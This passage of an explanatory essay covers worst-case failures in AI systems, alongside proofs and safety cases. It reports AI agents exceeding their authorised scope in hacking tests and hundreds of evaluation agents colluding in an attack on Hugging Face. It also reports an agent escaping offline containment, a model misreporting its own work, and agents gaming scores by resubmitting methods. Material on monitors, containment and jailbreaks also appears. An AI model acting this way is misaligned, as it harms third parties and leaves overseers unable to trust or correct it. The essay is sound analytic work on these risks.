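| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
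| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo variant | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence made attacks harder, but none stopped them. The defended networks did well against attacks they had trained on. After nine rounds, the final network beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. But the defended networks lost to new versions of the ring attack, with a larger ring or a different shape inside it. People find these differences slight and can defend against all the versions about equally easily. The networks evidently hadn't learned a general rule about rings, probably because rings are rare when KataGo plays itself and the number of possible variants is enormous.

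A failed attack can also make a system look safer than it is. Tseng's group trained a separate adversary against the network from the nine rounds, using less than 5 per cent of the computation spent on the defence. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, where its progress stalled. The adversary that had learned through all nine rounds won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits, so anyone who had tried only the separate adversary might have wrongly thought the network nearly safe at high visit counts. Experiments of this kind can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the best attack found so far.

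Some evidence also favors the defenders. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Wang's group thought that much more training of this kind might make KataGo require too much computation to exploit, and Tseng's group thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect it fully.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and KataGo has improved since. Its training website lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo has also released transformer networks. But the website's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they measure ordinary playing strength. KataGo was already much stronger than any person in 2022 and was still vulnerable to attack.

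### Small changes to images

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. An attacker can change a picture so slightly that people still see the same object, but the classifier names a different one. Researchers usually limit how much each pixel may change, then search for a change to each picture within that limit that causes an error. A classifier's adversarial accuracy is the share of pictures it still gets right after this search. An ordinary classifier gets almost none right, so researchers also train classifiers on altered pictures.

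*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 classifiers trained in this way and published up to 2024. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust one got 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures right and 75.28 per cent under attack, so its error rate almost quadrupled. The best ordinary classifier got 99.5 per cent of unaltered pictures right. Part of that difference comes from better network designs, but the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were still, on average, 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than similar designs without the special training.

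*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that a 2024 classifier correctly labelled 79.1 per cent of unaltered pictures and 53.1 per cent of pictures under attack on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. A 2020 classifier scored 70.5 and 40.0 per cent. Both scores have improved, but the gap between them has shrunk only from about 30 points to 26.

Developers of image classifiers have to give up some average performance to improve the worst case. Tseng's group chose Go partly because it has no such conflict in principle, since a program that never loses to the ring attack is a better Go player. Go also has exact rules, and an attacker has a limited set of legal moves. If defences fall short even in Go, they are likely to have more trouble with language models, which accept any text.

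### Ten alignment failures that training reduced

The best recent evidence that training can improve alignment comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten known faults, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, seeking power, and answering disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one processor, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

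Three to five public tests measured each fault. The score on a test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model resists 60 per cent of jailbreaks before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to full resistance. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across tests, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 0.53, but the geometric mean is 0. The geometric mean therefore penalises a method for its worst test, although each test's score is still an average over its prompts. Chen's group also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

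For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents never saw. The researchers then ran Petri, a program that stages conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault and length of conversation. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. In Go, too, defences worked against the attacks in the training data but much less well against other attacks.

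Twenty-eight human researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and on each one the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human method. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, the early version reached 65 per cent on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Alignment training can evidently need little data when somebody has named the fault and built a test for it, much as parsers could improve once researchers had the treebank.

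These methods reduced the faults but did not eliminate them. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system to see which mattered, the complete versions had closed between 23 and 29 per cent of the gap for agreeing with users' false beliefs. The team didn't check whether the gains last through long further training on other tasks. They also acknowledge that the method needs a test for the fault it is meant to correct, so it can't be used on faults that are rare or that nobody has thought of.

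A monitor also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen's group notes that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research can fail even if no agent cheats, because much of it consists of vague tasks that are hard to check. The results could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was aligned. Chen's group avoided much of this problem by choosing faults that tests can measure.

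### Opposite results for the same two models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, in September 2026. In the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within the scope users have authorised. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent.

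The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got the opposite result in simulated hacking exercises. A pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests, so the figures don't apply to the product that customers use. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that no real system came under attack.

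Both results can be correct, because they come from different tasks. AISI also counts completed attacks, so a model that tries just as often but fails more often will look better behaved. Astra is much better at hacking, so skill may explain part of the difference. More completed attacks still mean more harm to the people whose software is attacked, whatever the cause.

In a different exercise, UK AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in all, with live internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while looking for a way into the simulated network, took two actions outside the simulation that AISI hadn't authorized. The instructions named the networks it was allowed to attack but didn't explain how it could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. The hacking classifiers were again off.

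A person given the same instructions would probably have understood that the rest of the internet was off limits. Nobody can list everything an instruction leaves out, or every precondition of an action (the qualification problem). Training was supposed to supply such unstated limits, and it usually does, but it didn't in this case.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the shelved model

The most serious incident of 2026 was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during one of its hacking evaluations, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about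 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation calculated its scores.

An average error rate is reassuring when errors are independent, but here hundreds of agents failed together. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of joining such an attack, we would expect about one participant. Shared parameters could cause copies of a model to fail together, and so could the messages these agents exchanged. Testing agents one at a time would have missed the effect of the messages.

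In September OpenAI dropped its plan to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work to users. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model persist with difficult tasks and making sure it avoided unsafe or unauthorised actions.

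This conflict resembles the one in image classification, where training against attacks somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images. It also means progress on alignment can reverse. OpenAI had presented Astra as much better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but the next version fell short in this respect.

### Whether more data will close the gap

When a parser trained on newspapers did badly on forum posts, researchers could collect forum posts and train it on them. Further training can also have a lasting effect on some alignment failures. Chen's ten faults shrank after a few thousand examples or less than an hour of training, and Sol's tendency to exceed its target in OpenAI's test disappeared in the next model.

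A parser reads newspaper sentences that nobody picked to make it fail, whereas a Go program faces an opponent who searches for its weak points. An agent can find the gaps in its own training, because when it fails at a task it looks for other ways to do it, and some of those may break a rule that its training didn't cover. To take an invented figure, suppose one possible method in a thousand does, independently of the others. An agent that considers ten methods has about a 1 per cent chance of coming across one (1 − 0.999¹⁰), and an agent that considers a thousand has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), though it may still reject the method. A gap that hardly matters in a weak model can therefore matter a great deal in a persistent one, even if training has not got any worse.

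More examples would solve this only if the agent learned a general rule, such as asking before it touches anything outside its task. In the Go experiments, programs mostly learned particular attacks instead, even after seeing many examples of the same kind. Language models may generalise better, because they can learn a rule from its description as well as from examples. Astra's result in OpenAI's test suggests that it had learned a rule like this, but AISI's simulations suggest that the rule didn't hold everywhere.

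The record so far therefore looks more like Go than like parsing, but it is short. AISI's and OpenAI's tests cover a few models over a few months, whereas researchers improved parsers over about thirty years. Attacks on KataGo also became harder as its training included more of them, so a gap between average and worst-case performance can narrow even if it doesn't close.

Optimists can reply that people noticed these failures and acted on them, as Dewey and Christiano expected. On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended most work with its most capable models until it had better precautions. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from all customers. The usual cycle of finding and correcting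 failures evidently still works in some cases.

It worked less well in July, when nine days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had made the attack public by then. In low-stakes alignment, the possible loss grows with the number of decisions a system makes before anyone corrects it, and 1,200 agents can make many decisions in nine days. There may also be incidents that nobody has noticed. Rai reports that OpenAI is still reviewing what its newer models did during testing and has said it could find more.

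The reply is strongest for failures that leave traces and that people can repair, and much weaker for an agent that can hide what it has done. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model gave inaccurate reports of its own work.

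## Attaching proofs to learned systems

If people could prove that a system stays within its limits, they wouldn't have to rely on its own account of what it did. Those who proved compilers and operating systems correct had the source code and an exact statement of what it should do. Nobody writes the parameters of a learned system, but after training they are fixed numbers, and the network that uses them is an exact, if enormous, formula. Mathematicians can prove things about such a formula, but so far their results cover only narrow properties or fairly small networks.

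### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing guarantees that no sufficiently small change to a picture can alter a classifier's answer. Jeremy Cohen and two colleagues proved the standard version in 2019. It works for networks of any size, because the proof uses only the labels that the network gives. A picture is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel, and the method goes as follows:

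1. Add random noise to every number in the picture. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Have the network label the noisy copy, and repeat this with fresh noise, typically 100,000 times.
3. Take the most frequent label as the answer.
4. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of that label, usually with 99.9 per cent confidence.
5. If p is above one half, the answer is the same for every picture within a distance R of the original:

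R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 it is 2.326, so with noise of 0.5 the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The formula holds because the noisy copies form a cloud around the picture. If an attacker moves the picture a little, the whole cloud moves with it, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. This limits how fast the share of copies with the winning label can fall. The share falls fastest if the network changes its answer at a flat boundary directly across the attacker's path. If 99 per cent of the cloud starts on the near side, that boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16. Any smaller move leaves more than half of the cloud on the near side,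 so the most frequent label stays the same.

Step 4 is a statistical test whose trials are sure to be independent and from the right distribution, because the computer draws the noise itself. For each picture, there is still about a one in a thousand chance that the sample was misleading.

The certificate covers only very small changes to a picture. A distance of 1.16 lets an attacker change each of the roughly 150,000 numbers in an ImageNet photograph of the usual size by about 0.3 per cent of its range. That is too small a distance to turn a single black pixel white, which takes √3, or about 1.73. Rotating the picture by a few degrees usually moves it much further. The certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees that it makes the same mistake on every picture within the certified distance.

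Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right with a certificate of at least a given radius. Cohen's group reached 49 per cent on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. In 2022 another group reached 71 per cent by using a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which makes pictures harder to recognise. In the Cohen group's 2019 experiments, accuracy on unattacked pictures fell from 67 per cent with noise of 0.25 to 44 per cent with noise of 1.

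Researchers have also found certificates for text. Suppose a filter screens requests to a chatbot, and an attacker adds up to 20 words of gibberish to the end of a harmful request to get it past the filter. The defender can delete the last word, then the last two, and so on up to 20, run the filter on every version, and block the request if it flags any of them. One version is the original request, so if the filter flags that, no such ending can hide it. The proof is short, but it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, and it relies on a trained filter to decide what is harmful.

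### Checking a network's arithmetic

Other researchers prove things from a network's parameters. Their programs, called verifiers, take a network, a set of inputs and a property. They try either to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find an input for which it fails. Here is a network with one input x, between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(x, 0)

h₂ = max(−x, 0)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The quick method is to track the range of each quantity. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the bound. The estimate is too high because it allows h₁ and h₂ to be 1 at the same time, and no x makes both 1. A verifier therefore splits the problem into cases. If x is positive or zero, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1, which completes the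 proof.

With n such units there may be 2ⁿ cases, and in 2017 researchers proved that the general problem is NP-hard. As with satisfiability, programs can often check far fewer cases in practice by choosing their splits well. The same researchers verified properties of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 units. Dalrymple wrote in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) that formal methods were becoming applicable to networks with more than 100 million parameters. The largest language models have thousands of times as many.

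Besides size, another obstacle is defining what to prove. For large image networks, verifiers usually prove that tiny changes to one picture do not change its label. Engineers can define more useful properties for the collision-avoidance networks, because the inputs are distances, speeds and angles. For example, they can specify that the network must never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. A language model's input is text, and nobody knows how to define in terms of letters and words which replies would help someone commit a crime.

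### A world model, a specification and a verifier

David Dalrymple, a software engineer, and a group of colleagues including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed another approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want proofs about what an AI system's actions do to the world. A system would need three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
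- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. One could write this as

P(harm | the system's plan) − P(harm | no action) ≤ δ

If the system manages an electricity grid and δ is one in a million, the verifier has to prove that the plan adds at most one in a million to the chance of a blackout.

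In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only path to AI that is both more capable than people and certain to stay under control. They propose that AI systems discover useful algorithms, rewrite them as ordinary programs, and attach to each program a proof that it meets its specification. Computers would not run a program without a valid proof, and machines that make DNA would not build a molecule without a proof that it was safe. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood.

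Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the programs in use would not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Learning would find the solutions, and future AI systems would convert them into programs that resemble logic-based AI. This conversion is doubtful because nobody has turned a good translation network into a readable program of similar quality, and the history of Cyc and of hand-written grammars suggests that much of what such a network has learned cannot be stated briefly.

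#### Where the old difficulties return

A world model is a formal theory of action and change, so anyone writing one faces the problems McCarthy and Hayes faced. Someone modeling the grid has to specify that opening one switch doesn't change the other switches (the frame problem), and that the current then moves to other lines and may overload them (a ramification). They also have to include the possibility that the switch has rusted shut (the qualification problem), because the proof covers only the obstacles in the model.

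Ammann proposes two ways to deal with this. The modelling language would be able to express uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. A monitor would also compare incoming measurements with the model while the system runs, and a simpler backup controller could take over if they didn't match. The monitor is a sensible answer to the qualification problem, because it can detect a wrong current without any information about rust. But it works only if the mismatch appears before the damage is done and the backup controller has a safe action available.

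Critics doubt that anyone can write adequate models of the dangers that matter most. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, and that they can guarantee things about the physical world only with models and measurements that nobody has. Whether a DNA molecule is harmful, for example, depends on how it behaves in living cells and bodies. Dalrymple had conceded that verifying fully general AI "may be impossible". He hoped instead to use such AI to write specifications for particular ambitious tasks, and then solutions that people can certify.

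Proponents mainly reply that AI systems can write the formal models and proofs. Choi had complained that formal logic needs an oracle to supply the right variables and rules, and a language model is now a candidate for that role. Proofs like the one about seL4 took people years of work, so automating that work would remove a real obstacle. But it wouldn't establish whether a world model is complete. A system that misses the fact that the car has to be at the car wash could also leave the car out of a world model, and every proof based on that model would still be valid.

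### Learned systems propose, small programs check

Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and almost none of them is a proof of anything interesting. Yet Tegmark and Omohundro note that a checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. A learned system can therefore search for proofs, however unreliable it is, because people need to trust only the checker and the axioms.

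AI systems have quickly become better at proving theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of MetaMath theorems in 2020 and that a Meta system proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. Most later work uses Lean, a language in which a small central program checks each proof. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. In April 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of 658 problems (about 7 per cent) in a collection from an American undergraduate competition. By December, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 88 per cent of that collection.

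AI systems can also write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. Tegmark helped run a 2025 test of this with more than 12,000 specifications. General language models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, and on 27 per cent in Lean. Models have improved since, so these rates are probably out of date.

Most of the tasks were small, and models can write far more code than anyone has verified. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The toolkit is almost twice as long as seL4, but the rebuilt version came without a proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a proof is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. A program can pass tests by storing the expected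 answers, but a proof has to cover every input.

The same division of labour works for some physical systems. Suppose a heating controller halves the gap x between a room's temperature and its target every minute, and let V(x) = x². After a minute V has fallen to x²/4, whatever x was, so the temperature always approaches the target, and nobody has to simulate every possible starting temperature. For a complicated system controlled by a neural network, an AI system can train a second network to serve as V, and a checker can verify that its value always falls. The proof covers every state in the model, but it may not hold for the real system if the model leaves something out, such as an open window.

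#### Why "safe" is harder to state than a theorem

If a sorting program's specification requires the output to be in ascending order but not to contain the same numbers as the input, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a checker will accept the proof. Mathematicians can usually state a theorem exactly because they have already defined its terms. "Safe" has no such definition, and no checker can detect that a specification leaves out something people care about.

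Some specifications look easy to write. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is "quite easy" to state that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But they mention that for 15 years the code that protected American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. Software that required this code would have met a specification of this kind. For requirements such as not driving humanity extinct, they suggest starting with easier problems.

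A separate 2025 test used 189 small programming tasks to compare how well models write code, specifications and proofs. On a single attempt, the best model wrote correct code for 61 per cent of the tasks, an adequate specification for 51 per cent and a valid proof for 3.6 per cent. Proofs were the weakest part, but they are also the easiest to improve through training, because Lean checks every attempt automatically. The researchers needed reference answers to mark the specifications, and nobody has one for "safe". Ammann expects that as proving gets easier, trust will depend mostly on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine themselves.

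People will want AI systems to help with that examination too, since the models will be large. Ammann's approach assumes that nobody has to trust those systems blindly, but she acknowledges that their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds speculative research, has backed this approach with £59 million. Dalrymple designed its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024. He wanted to show that AI operating under mathematical guarantees could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids. The results were supposed to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's proposals.

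ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a non-profit £18 million to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. His reasoning fits Sutton's argument that general methods tend to overtake specialised ones. ARIA redirected the money to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

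Next, ARIA abandoned the planned second phase of its work on physical applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk systems might not become openly available. In her May 2026 plan, Nora Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director, added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

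In August 2026 ARIA moved the wider research area, Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, into a new one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, without reducing its remit or changing any active funding. In September the programme opened a rolling call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA requires them to work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

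ARIA said that AI had advanced too fast for the original plan, much as MIRI had said when its agent foundations team left. It did not list failed proofs among its reasons. But the programme has also moved to the area where people can most easily specify what they want. Verified software can limit what a badly aligned AI system is able to break into, though it won't make the system pursue the right goals. There is a precedent in an earlier American military project, where, Ammann notes, verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter.

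### Safety cases

Engineers rarely have a proof that covers a whole aircraft or reactor, and a test score alone would not satisfy their regulators. In several such industries they write a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. A safety case for training an AI agent might contain these claims:

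| Claim | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach outside computers | A proof about the firewall, and attempts to break out | Whether the firewall's rules cover every route |
| The agent rarely tries to | Many test runs | Whether it recognises tests |
| If it tries, people stop it in time | Drills with staged attempts | Whether the monitor notices a well-hidden attempt |

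Such a document can include both proofs and test scores, each supporting the claim it suits. The firewall is a good subject for a proof, and Dalrymple named a verified firewall as a leading candidate for ARIA's first demonstration. However, the claims are not independent, because a more capable agent may be better at finding routes, recognising tests and hiding its attempts all at once.

OpenAI adopted the idea after the incidents of summer 2026. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a leading model. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, but the paper calls that "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new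 levels of capability bring unexpected complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a proposal that developers should avoid rewarding agents for cheating, and set thresholds that block a run if the model recognises too often that it is in a test. They should also use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own containment systems, and store the agents' records where nobody can alter them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody responds to a serious alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

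These guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to customers. The company also said it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depended heavily on containment and monitoring during training. Its safety argument therefore rests largely on what the model can do, and less on what it is trying to do.

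In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the September guidelines a good list of aspirations and far better than current practice. He did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on a list of risks that somebody has to think of in advance, which is the qualification problem again. He also wanted developers to treat an attempt at harm as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for tactical reasons.

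Someone also has to judge a safety case. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the reviewers work for the company whose training run they may veto. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, describes a broader proposal by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Under shared industry standards, every company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The level would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.
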